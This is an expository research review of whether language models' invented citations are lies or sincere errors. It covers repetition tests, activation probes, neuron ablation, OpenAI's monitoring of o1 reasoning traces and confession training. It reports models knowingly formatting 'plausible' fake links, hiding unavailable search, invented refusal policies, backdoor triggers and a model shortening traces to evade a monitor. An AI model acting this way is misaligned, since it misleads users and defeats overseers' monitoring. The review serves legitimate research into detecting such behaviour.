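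Checking a title also differs from writing one, because the author question supplies a finished title. When GPT-4 wrote "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", it had to choose "Introduction" before the rest of the title existed. The first four words were the complete title of a real book, and the title became an invented one only with the words that followed. A model may therefore be able to recognise an invented title once it is complete, even if it could not do so while writing it. A system could use this ability by drafting a list, checking each title and deleting the doubtful ones. The experiment did not allow this, since models had to supply five titles.

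Research on other kinds of questions suggests that models sometimes fail to use what they have learned. *HACK* (2025) describes models giving wrong answers with high certainty despite having the correct information, and finds such cases in larger and post-trained models too. Invented works differ because they have no correct author for a model to have learned, so the model could only detect that it has no author to recall.

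None of the questions separated real from invented titles well for Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, so there is little sign that it had useful information and failed to use it. It may have lacked the information, or it may have been too weak to answer the questions or compare the lists properly. We can't distinguish these explanations from a poor result because the same model did the comparing.

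### Titles that come up again

Naser gave each of the ten models every prompt three times, rather than asking about a finished title. Works that appeared in two or three of the runs matched a real publication 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for works that appeared in only one.

Agreement between models is an even better filter. The share of titles that are real rises from 16.5% when one model gives them to 87.4% when two do and 95.6% when three or more do.

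Naser's explanation is that a model that has memorised a real work from its training text tends to retrieve it again, while a model that is inventing a plausible title invents a different one next time. The author test fits this explanation, but neither result shows that a title that appears only once is fabricated. As with Shanahan and colleagues' regeneration test, answers can vary because a model has many real works to choose from, and more than a quarter of the citations that appeared only once were real.

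Several features of the study probably make the filters look better than they would be for references recalled from memory:

- Naser's totals appear to include answers in which models chose papers from a supplied list. If the filter results include those answers too, models agreed partly because they had just read the same real titles.
- Many of the unmatched citations were real papers with garbled details. When Naser checked 75 near-matches with a web search, 71 were real. If a model garbles the same real title in two different ways, it can count as two one-off fabrications.
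- Works that keep coming up are usually famous. The real papers that models cited had median citation counts from about 360 to more than 1,100, depending on the model. A researcher who kept only repeated citations would lose many obscure but genuine papers.

About 11% of the citations that appeared in more than one run didn't match anything, and these are more relevant to whether the models believe the works exist. Some must be garbled titles of real papers, but others may be nonexistent works that a model produces repeatedly. If the model also named the same authors in each new session, and said the work existed when asked in several different ways, sincere error would explain the citation much better than it explains a title that never comes up again. Naser did not question the models about these titles.

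### What newer models might do

No published study appears to have repeated the author test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The detection results therefore describe models from 2023 or earlier, which are far weaker than current ones. Research on newer models gives reasons to expect both better and worse results.

Newer models differ greatly in how accurately they name authors. Topaz and colleagues looked at references that named a real biomedical paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, models typically gave the correct first author and invented the others.

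Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such references almost equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of their responses, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. The author test would therefore probably flag many more real papers as fabricated when Sonnet 4.5 cites them, even though it names real papers about as often as Opus 4.6. This is strong evidence that a model can learn that a paper exists without learning who wrote it.

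The pattern of errors also suggests asking for the first author alone. If three answers each listed five authors and shared only the first, the score would be about 0.2, not far above the usual score for an invented work. With only the first author, the score would be 1. But lucky agreement would also be more likely, since a model that guesses Tukey for every paper on data analysis would pass more often.

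Post-training could make the test less reliable by making false answers more stable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined factual answers to which small post-trained models gave a probability of at least 95%. Sampling each question ten times and checking for agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, because the models mostly repeated their mistakes. This is partly because the study included only very confident answers, which vary little between samples. None of the questions were about references.

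If the same thing happened with citations, a model might name the same false authors in every session for a paper it had invented. The test would then classify the paper as real, and the model would seem to remember a work it had never read about. Researchers could check for this by inventing titles, making sure that no such works exist, and asking the model who wrote them. Consistent answers about those titles could not come from memory.

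A new test would also have to record refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of Topaz and colleagues' requests, and a procedure that repeats each request until it gets five titles would hide them. Researchers could then ask about the titles the model did give and see whether it tends to hold back works whose authors it can't consistently name.

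## Looking inside the model: probes, neurons and circuits

The evidence so far comes from what models write. With open-weight models, researchers can also read the activations. These should contain some sign that the cited work isn't real if the model is lying, but not if it is making a sincere error.

### Looking for a general truth signal

One way to find out what a model treats as true is to train a probe to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. If the same probe then classified invented citations as false, that would be good evidence that the model represented them as false when it wrote them.

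In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi tried this on Tülu-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Naboulsi trained the probe on 4,026 statements about common misconceptions and school science, with one true and one false statement for each source question. Before looking at any citations, Naboulsi used held-out statements to choose which layer to read. The probe had an AUC of 0.947 on those statements.

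Naboulsi then applied the truth probe to 4,587 citations that Tülu-3-8B had written, of which 2,363 were fabricated and 2,224 were real. The AUC was 0.434, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Twenty probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, and 30% of them were at least as far from 0.5 as the truth probe, so its score is consistent with chance. No layer scored above 0.528.

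This result does not support the idea that the model was lying. If the model had represented its invented citations as false in the same way it represented false statements about science, the probe should have scored much higher.

An AUC of about 0.5 doesn't show that the model believed its invented citations were real, either. The result would be the same if the citations all looked true, if they all looked false, or if the probe found nothing relevant in them. The last explanation is quite plausible, because a list of names, a title and a page range isn't a statement that can be true or false. A fairer test would put each reference into a sentence claiming that the work exists.

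Truth probes also often fail on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, separately for school science questions, high-school biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. In two small models, the three directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities between -0.15 and 0.15 (1 would mean the same direction). In a third model, they partly overlapped. The direction from the science questions helped with related subjects but not with misconceptions.

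A model could have a separate signal for whether a citation is real, which a general truth probe would miss. Before the experiment, Naboulsi committed to treating a score near chance as failed transfer, not as proof that the model has no such signal.

### Probes trained on citations

Naboulsi also trained a probe directly on half of the citations and tested it on the other half, which came from different questions. The AUC was 0.886. The activations therefore contain information that separates most fabricated citations from real ones, even though the truth probe did not detect it.

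The citation probe doesn't seem to work just by recognising difficult questions, on which a model might fabricate more. Naboulsi estimated each question's difficulty from how often a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave any citation in four attempts, which is a coarse measure. A probe trained to predict this measure from the activations separated fabricated citations from real ones with an AUC of only 0.522. On questions about obscure works and questions with no correct answer, the difficulty probe scored 0.530 and the citation probe 0.895.

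Other differences between the real and fabricated citations might explain some of the probe's accuracy. The questions covered law, science and medicine. Across all the models in the study, an automated judge checked the citations that database searches had failed to confirm, and it accepted 57% of the legal ones as real but only 27% of the medical ones. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy just by recognising a court case. The judge's most common mistake was to label a real work as fabricated, so the probe may also have learned what makes a work hard to find online.

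Naboulsi planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model, but it didn't fit on the available hardware, so the results come from a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter one. Naboulsi concludes only that a linear probe can decode a signal correlated with fabrication, and explicitly refuses to infer that the model "represents or knows that a citation is fake".

Chen and colleagues took references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tagged the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and ran the text through the model again. For each field and layer, they trained a probe to predict from a token's activations whether that field was wrong. They split the training and test data by topic, so no topic appeared in both.

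The probes worked well on the citation field they were trained on, with AUCs from 0.812 to 0.922, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. They were probably not detecting a single internal label for "this work does not exist". We would expect probes that detected such a label to transfer better, because an invented work will often have a wrong title, wrong authors and a wrong DOI.

As with the truth probe, failed transfer doesn't prove there is no shared signal. The activations for people's names and for the digits of a DOI may differ so much that one probe can't read both. The result also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields.

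Most of these probes don't test existence. Models give the wrong authors for many real papers, so a probe that detects wrong authors can work well without any information about whether the paper exists. The title probe comes closest to testing existence, because a title with no match usually belongs to an invented work. Its highest AUC was 0.888, at the last of the model's 64 layers.

### What the text alone reveals

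Activations also encode the text the model is processing, so a probe can pick up any difference in wording between real and invented references, whether or not the model has learned which works exist.

Naser tested how well a classifier could tell verified citations from unverified ones using only the text of the reference, without a database or access to the model that wrote it. The classifier used 27 features, such as the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and the form of the DOI. On 69,557 citations from ten models, the best version, which combined many small decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.876. A logistic regression on the same features reached 0.726.

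The unverified references were on average more recent and had fewer authors, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the verified ones. No single feature had an AUC above 0.619, so the classifier's accuracy came from combining many weak features. On models that the classifier hadn't trained on, its AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

Naser's 0.876 and Naboulsi's 0.886 come from different citations, labelled in different ways, so the small gap means nothing. Naser's figure may also be too high, because models often repeat the same real works and a random split can put copies of one reference in both the training and the test data. Naser's result still shows that a probe could plausibly score above 0.8 on citations by using little more than their text.

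Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their probe for wrong years did best at layer 2, with an AUC of 0.830, and got worse in later layers. By layer 2, a model has processed little more than the tokens and some of their context, so the probe might just have learned that certain years are often wrong. The author probe already scored about 0.9 in the early layers and rose to 0.935 at layer 46. That rise is more likely to reflect something the model has recalled about the authors, but it is small compared with the early-layer score.

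The same problem affects hallucination research more generally. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods with a simple word-similarity score that uses no information from inside a model. The score alone reached an AUC of 0.98 on one popular benchmark and 0.89 on a set of legal questions drawn from Dahl and colleagues' work. In both, the prompt contained a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector could use differences in their wording.

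Probes can sometimes detect more than wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested probes on a benchmark where models wrote their own answers and word similarity did no better than chance. Two trained probes still reached an AUC of about 0.91. On another benchmark of that kind, none of the 22 methods clearly beat chance. We therefore can't tell from a high AUC alone whether a probe has found more than wording.

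### Separating wording from memory

The simplest control is to train a text-only classifier on the same references as the probe, with the same split, and see how much better the probe does. The text classifier should be strong. A model's activations are the product of many layers of processing, so it doesn't show much if the probe only beats a logistic regression on word counts.

A second control would probe the activations of a model that reads the text instead of the model that wrote it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes this method, in which the reading model is called the "observer". If a probe on the observer separates real citations from invented ones as well as a probe on the writer does, the signal doesn't depend on anything particular to the writer.

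The observer may also have learned which works exist. Researchers could rule this out by choosing real works published after the observer's training data ends but before the writer's does, and comparing them with invented works given the same dates. Only the writer could then recognise the real works.

Swapping titles would be a more direct test. Researchers could take real papers on the same narrow topic, from the same venue and year, and exchange their titles. The swapped references would describe papers that don't exist, but they would contain the same titles and author lists as the real references, and so the same title lengths and numbers of authors. Features like Naser's would barely help distinguish the two sets. A probe that could still tell them apart would probably be using what the model had learned about which authors wrote which papers. Researchers could then apply that probe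 to references the model had invented.

None of this shows what information the model had before it wrote the reference. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model has committed to an error before it writes anything, but their probes read each token after it is in the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) instead reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written its first token. Any signal found there can't come from the text of the reference, which hasn't been written yet, but it could still come from the wording of the question.

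### Turning neurons up and down

Probes only show that information is present. To find out what affects the model's output, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons that were more active when a field was wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer as

|a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖,

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the set of weights through which it affects the layer's output, and y is that output.

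They then trained a logistic regression to predict errors from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data, keeping neurons that were selected in more than 60% of these runs and predicted errors when active. Of about 1.77 million neurons, they kept 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neurons met these criteria.

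Next they changed these neurons' activations while the model wrote new references. The table lists how often each field was correct when they changed the activations of that field's own neurons.

| Field | Unaltered model | Neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Neurons amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
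| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Amplifying the title neurons fourfold had by far the largest effect. Nearly all the output still followed the required format, but hardly any titles were correct. Accuracy in the other fields also fell sharply, with no correct author lists and only 2.4% of DOIs correct. Doubling the activations had little effect on titles, which were still correct 73.2% of the time. So amplifying these neurons strongly can cause errors, but this doesn't establish how much they contribute to ordinary fabrication.

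Silencing the neurons is more informative about that, but the evidence is weak. Each condition covered ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, or about 100 references. If we treat these as independent, the standard error of the difference in title accuracy is

√(0.763 × 0.237/100 + 0.828 × 0.172/100) ≈ 0.057.

The gain of 6.5 percentage points is only slightly larger than this, so it could easily be due to chance. Silencing also made years and venues less accurate than they were with the unaltered model.

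Chen and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with random neurons. Silencing the selected neurons gave better results than silencing random ones in four fields and nearly the same result for venues. The p-value was 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their test treated each of the five fields as one data point and dropped the near tie. With four fields left, the lowest p-value the test can produce is (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625, so no result could have met the threshold.

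The random control is also odd, because silencing an equally small random set of neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points, a large drop for such a tiny fraction of the model. Much of the apparent benefit of silencing the selected neurons comes from this drop in the control.

Even if the effect on titles is real, it wouldn't mean that these neurons represent a title as invented. If they did, amplifying them in an honest model should make it cite fewer invented works, but in the experiment the titles became much less accurate. The model had to supply a fixed number of references, so it couldn't decline, but it could have chosen works it remembered better. A simpler explanation is that the neurons help to produce invented titles, for example by favouring generic academic phrases, without representing anything as false.

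### The familiar-name circuit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines it. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that they could match to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others, and called a group of connected features a circuit.

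In a chat, some "can't answer" features are active by default and push the model towards replying that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it declines because the "can't answer" features stay active.

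The researchers tested this account by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model then consistently said that he played chess. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024) had already reported related patterns that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Altering those patterns could make a model refuse to answer questions about people and films it knew.

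The circuit can also go wrong without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

The features for known entities and known answers were weakly active for Karpathy, while the known-answer features were inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, the model declined that question too. When they activated them in the Batson question, it made up an answer. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the default refusal, and then had to produce some paper.

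The ImageNet paper exists, so this is a wrong attribution and not a fabricated citation. But the same process could easily produce a fabricated one. If a familiar name or topic suppresses the refusal and the model can't recall a suitable work, it will write a plausible title.

If many fabricated citations arise this way, it would be inaccurate to call them lies. The circuit responds to whether the name in the question is familiar, before the model has written any title, and nothing in it represents a particular paper as nonexistent. A person might similarly recognise a researcher's name, assume she can recall one of his papers, and say the first title that comes to mind. She would be wrong about what she can remember, but she might never have considered whether he wrote that paper. Her attitude is closer to indifference, or to having no belief about the paper, than to a sincere belief that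 the paper exists.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the model could be checking titles in a way the researchers didn't see. The citation result comes from questions about only two people. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer.

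The circuit also doesn't directly explain what happened in *Mata*. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT to "provide case law", he gave no name for it to recognise, so a familiar subject, such as airline law, would have had to suppress the refusal instead. ChatGPT is also a different system and may not have had such a default refusal in early 2023.

### A decodable signal and a belief

Brain-imaging studies have found that people's brains can also respond differently to true and false memories, even when participants report both as genuine. A researcher with a scanner could tell which memories were false, but we wouldn't accuse the participants of lying, because the difference in their brains hadn't affected what they believed.

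The same could be true of a model. Even if the right controls showed that Naboulsi's citation probe was detecting more than wording, its AUC of 0.886 would be compatible with sincere error. The activations for an invented work might differ because the model had never seen it in training, even though the model treated the work as real in everything it did. The signal would count against sincere error only if it worked like a belief that the citation is false or doubtful.

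A failed probe doesn't settle the question either, because a probe can miss information that is in the activations. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that linear probes detected hallucinated tokens with an AUC of only 0.543 to 0.574, while features that needed no access to the activations reached 0.770 to 0.833, and concludes that the model does not "know" it is hallucinating. But on Naboulsi's citations, the truth probe scored 0.434 and the citation-trained probe scored 0.886, though both used activations from the same model.

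The signal that the citation-trained probe found still needs Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use, because Naboulsi leaves open whether changing that signal would affect what the model writes. If shifting it towards "fabricated" changed neither the model's citations nor its answers about whether a real case exists, the probe had probably found something that only correlates with fabrication, such as a short author list.

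## What reasoning models write before they cite

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. If the model doubts that a work exists, the doubt may appear in the trace even when the answer presents the work as real. OpenAI found apparent examples in 2024 when it searched the traces of its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, for signs of deception.

### How OpenAI monitored o1

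OpenAI (2024) published the first results in the September version of its *o1 System Card*, a report on the models' safety tests. It used GPT-4o as a monitor to check each trace and answer for deception, which meant knowingly giving the user incorrect information, or leaving out something crucial so that the user might form a false belief. The monitor checked 102,443 responses by o1-preview to synthetic prompts, which stood in for real ChatGPT conversations.

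The monitor flagged 811 responses, or 0.79%. OpenAI grouped the flags by the reasons the monitor gave, and the largest group was what it calls "intentional hallucinations". In these 389 responses (0.38% of the total), the answer was wrong and the trace contained some evidence that o1-preview was aware of this. They occurred mainly when a user asked for articles, websites, books or similar sources that o1-preview couldn't easily check without a search tool.

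In the December version of the card, OpenAI (2024) reported far fewer flags. The percentages in the table are shares of all 102,443 responses.

| Reason for the flag | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional hallucination | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 (0.18%) | Not listed |
| Overconfident answer | 18 (0.02%) | Not listed |
| Invented policy | Not listed | 91 (0.09%) |
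| Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |
| All flags | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.18%, which OpenAI gives as 0.17%) |

The drop may reflect a better model, but OpenAI is inconsistent about which model produced the responses. It attributes the December results to o1 but also writes that the responses came from o1-preview, perhaps in a sentence left over from September.

Neither version reports how many prompts asked for references, so 0.38% isn't the rate at which o1-preview knowingly invented sources when asked for them. If 300 of the 389 cases involved references and 1% of all prompts asked for them, o1-preview would have knowingly invented some in about 29% of those requests. If 10% of prompts did, the rate would be about 3%.

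It is also unclear how many flags were correct. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of deceptive and honest responses, but this is weak evidence about its flags when deception is so rare. If it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of honest responses, those mistakes would account for about half of the September flags.

Some flags clearly had little to do with lying. In about half of the December cases, o1 invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. For example, it refused to help with a study plan for a Chinese university because it decided this would be academic cheating. OpenAI doesn't consider this deception, and a model that acts on a false belief about its rules seems to be making a sincere error.

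### The brownie links and the X-ray papers

The September card includes a trace from a long conversation about brownie recipes. The assistant had already given a recipe with a few references, and the user asked for more. In the trace, o1-preview planned a clearly formatted list with descriptions and "actual or plausible links", then added a reminder that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones".

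o1-preview began its answer with "Sure" and listed twelve references. The first was an "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" from Sally's Baking Addiction, a real baking site, with a link and a summary of the page's advice. According to OpenAI, none of the twelve references exists, and the model didn't tell the user that it could not look anything up.

In the December example, a user discussing detectors asked o1 to cite relevant papers. In its trace, o1 listed a 2018 paper by Souza and Santos, "X-ray optics: Focusing and collimation techniques for synchrotron radiation", with a journal, volume, issue and page range. It described the paper's contents and added three more references.

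OpenAI writes that this trace suggests o1 knew it could neither make up nor find references. The published excerpt doesn't show this. In it, o1 chooses topics, decides to provide references on them and starts the list. OpenAI replaced part of the trace with a summary, so the evidence may be in the missing part. OpenAI also made only a quick search for the first paper and couldn't find it. The brownie trace is much better evidence, because it includes a comment on the links.

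### The dispute over the links

OpenAI was encouraged that its monitor had found no case of o1-preview purposely deceiving a user except to satisfy the user's request. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, was unconvinced, because someone who asks for references presumably wants real ones. Demski asked o1-preview whether such a user wants plausible-looking URLs or only valid ones. It answered that users generally expect valid ones, and that plausible URLs that lead nowhere can be misleading. Demski concluded that o1-preview had at least skipped an obvious check, but thought it more plausible that it had deliberately tried to deceive the user, contrary to its own understanding of the request.

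Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, questioned whether o1-preview knew that the links were fake. A model that can't retrieve a web page may still have memorized its address in training, as models do with many addresses. Sally's Baking Addiction does have many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the link's address as real when Branwen asked about it. Branwen also pointed out that "plausible" can mean reasonable. Someone who has never visited Wikipedia's page on brownies could still work out its likely address and suggest it in good faith.

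Another participant replied that o1-preview had contrasted plausible links with actual ones while noting that it couldn't retrieve URLs. This makes "not an actual link" the more natural reading, though the participant accepted that the case wasn't conclusive.

Others attributed the links to how models write. As with references, a model that has started a web address will usually finish it, guessing any details it can't remember. A reasoning model could look back at the finished link and judge whether it was real, but failing to do so might show a lack of skill rather than deception. This could explain why the addresses were wrong, but not why o1-preview planned to write plausible links before it began its answer.

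Neither Demski's question nor Branwen's settles what o1-preview believed. Its reply to Demski shows that it had information about what users want, but it may not have used that information when answering the brownie request. GPT-4o's acceptance of the link is weak evidence because it is a different model, and chatbots often accept invented works when asked about them.

### From a trace to a belief

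We can conclude from the brownie trace that o1-preview cited the recipes insincerely only if we assume that the trace reflects what produced the answer and that "plausible" meant something close to "made up".

Research on other tasks gives reason to doubt the first assumption. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) compared the claims in chemistry models' traces with the structures of the molecules being described. One model, Chem-R, invented at least one functional group (a characteristic cluster of atoms) in 35% of its traces. Such errors occurred even when a model's final molecule was exactly right. The paper suggests that the traces may be more useful as a scratchpad than as explanations.

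A trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 answered health questions that included a patient's self-diagnosis. In its traces, the model was wary of the diagnosis and didn't visibly use it as evidence, yet it became more likely to choose that diagnosis. OpenAI attributes this to less faithful traces. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar problem in GPT-5.2, which wrote that it should not use a hint but still became more likely to choose a wrong answer.

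The sentence about plausible links might therefore be a stock remark that had no effect on what o1-preview wrote. OpenAI could test this by deleting the sentence, letting the model continue, and counting the invented links over many attempts. If the number changed, the sentence was probably affecting the answer.

Unfaithful reasoning traces weaken the case that a model believed its citations were real more than the case that it knew they were fake, because a trace may leave out the model's doubts. An explicit admission of fabrication is harder to dismiss, since the user's request didn't call for one.

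The second assumption is weaker, because "plausible" could describe a link that o1-preview thought would probably work, or one that it was sure it had made up. In the first case, it would be overstating its confidence, and OpenAI had a separate category for overconfident answers. In OpenAI's example of that category, o1-preview had to find a word that fitted six clues. It considered "Battle" and "Hope" as alternatives to "Magic", and wrote that it should perhaps tell the user to check. It then answered "Magic" without any warning. Whether an answer is classified as overconfident or as an intentional hallucination can depend on how the monitor interprets a few words.

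Also, o1-preview mentions only the links in its trace. Perhaps it believed that Sally's Baking Addiction had an "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" and guessed only the address. If so, only the link would be insincere, and citing the recipe would be a sincere error.

Despite these doubts, such cases are the best candidates so far for insincere citation. Agrawal and colleagues questioned models about titles the models had already written, and Chen and colleagues applied probes to references already in the text. Neither method shows what a model took into account when it decided to cite something. In the brownie case, o1-preview wrote that it couldn't retrieve real links before it gave any in its answer. It treated this as a reason to write plausible ones and didn't tell the user. If it had believed the links were real, we would not expect the remark about retrieval. OpenAI counted at most 389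 such cases and published only one clear trace, but one clear case would be enough to show that models can cite insincerely.

An insincere citation is not necessarily a lie. A plan to "format plausible ones" fits indifference to the truth at least as well as lying, because the plan is to produce links that look right, whether or not they are.

### Invented sources in later system cards

OpenAI later monitored samples of conversations that represented real use, and defined deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 2.1% from the reasoning version of GPT-5. On a validation set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. The flag rates aren't comparable with the 0.79% for o1-preview, because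 both the conversations and the definition had changed.

OpenAI reported a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2. It counts "fabricating facts or citations" as one kind of deception but gives no separate figure for it, so the overall rate could fall even if the model knowingly invented sources just as often or more often. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reported more flags for fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4, but it suspects that some were false alarms caused by how it removes identifying details from conversations.

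Results are clearer for a related problem, in which a model needs a search tool that doesn't work. With a broken browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of whether a model tells the user that search is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This test scores only the final message, so unfaithful reasoning traces can't distort the result. These results suggest that training can make models more open about what they couldn't look up, but the tests weren't specifically about references.

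Strict instructions can lead models to make up answers. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to make up an answer, partly because some prompts set strict requirements, such as replying only with an integer. Naser's demand for at least eight papers may have had a similar effect.

OpenAI also counts some failures to cite as deception. The only category in which GPT-5 did worse than o3 was deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them, though in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks another such behaviour, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1. Leaving out a citation may break a rule, but it doesn't involve presenting a nonexistent work as real.

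Newer models can invent more sources than older ones when working without a search tool. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of Chinese open-weight models, each with one release from 2025 and one from 2026, on research-level mathematics without internet access. In every pair, the newer model gave more fake references per response, mostly because it cited far more often. The share of references that were fake rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek and from 5.3% to 13.8% for Kimi. It stayed about the same in one Qwen pair and fell in the other.

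The paper conjectures that training with search tools taught the newer models to cite sources routinely, and that they keep doing so when the tools are missing. This habit could produce invented references without any plan to deceive. To distinguish habit from deception, researchers would need to check whether the models' traces mention the missing tool before the first citation.

Traces may also be becoming less useful for this purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in them. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace could make it write a disproportionately short one, and it occasionally escaped detection. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning. So if Astra rarely wrote that it was inventing a source, that would be weaker evidence of sincerity than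 the same result from o1.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another way to get a model to admit what it has done. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, on request after its answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer.

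In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its trace that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first sentence has only 11 words. It admitted in its confession that it had not complied. Like the volume and page numbers of an invented article, the false word counts make an unchecked answer look precise.

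In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of failures that it concealed or missed would be higher. For example, if it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed.

Almost all of these missed confessions happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore doesn't seem to reveal errors the model is unaware of, which makes sense if a confession draws on information the model already has. But OpenAI inferred that the model was unaware, so a missing confession can't prove that an error was sincere.

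The training also worked when OpenAI used a weak judge that the model could fool. The answers became less accurate, according to a stronger judge, but the confessions became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing a trace, so they could still be useful if traces become less informative.

OpenAI's tests covered hallucinations, but OpenAI doesn't mention any involving citations. Researchers could compare what a model confesses after citing invented cases with what it confesses after citing equally obscure real ones. Even if the model admitted doubt only about the invented cases, it might not have noticed the problem until it reread its answer.

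### Low belief and firm commitment

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to rate how likely each of their own answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. They call the first rating belief and the second commitment, and subtract belief from commitment to get the gap. In one set of scenarios, instructing Qwen3-32B to give plainly false answers lowered its reported belief by an average of 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for false answers generally lowered belief more than commitment.

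Other tests used situations that pressured models to deceive without telling them to lie. Low reported belief still helped identify deceptive answers, with an AUC of up to 0.89. Reported belief also stayed low when the same model rated the answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions.

On one reading of the brownie case, o1-preview showed this gap between belief and commitment, since it doubted the links but presented them firmly. However, Asad and colleagues didn't test citations, and they excluded ordinary errors, which may include most invented references. They also caution that a model's ratings don't directly establish what it believes internally.

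Their experiments on hidden triggers show why high ratings need the same caution. The experiments used models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. The training may have changed what they believed or only what they reported.

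## Whether training rewards invented citations

Ordinary training might unintentionally produce an assistant that invents papers. A model may invent references because it never learned the real ones. It may also have learned that answers score higher in training when they include sources, whether or not the sources exist. The second possibility gives more reason to doubt the model's sincerity, because a model with that habit can cite works without believing anything about them.

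### Errors that come from predicting text

A model can produce falsehoods simply because it predicts text well. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about someone who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working correctly. But a model that writes many such sentences unprompted will get nearly all of them wrong, because no rule determines who ate what.

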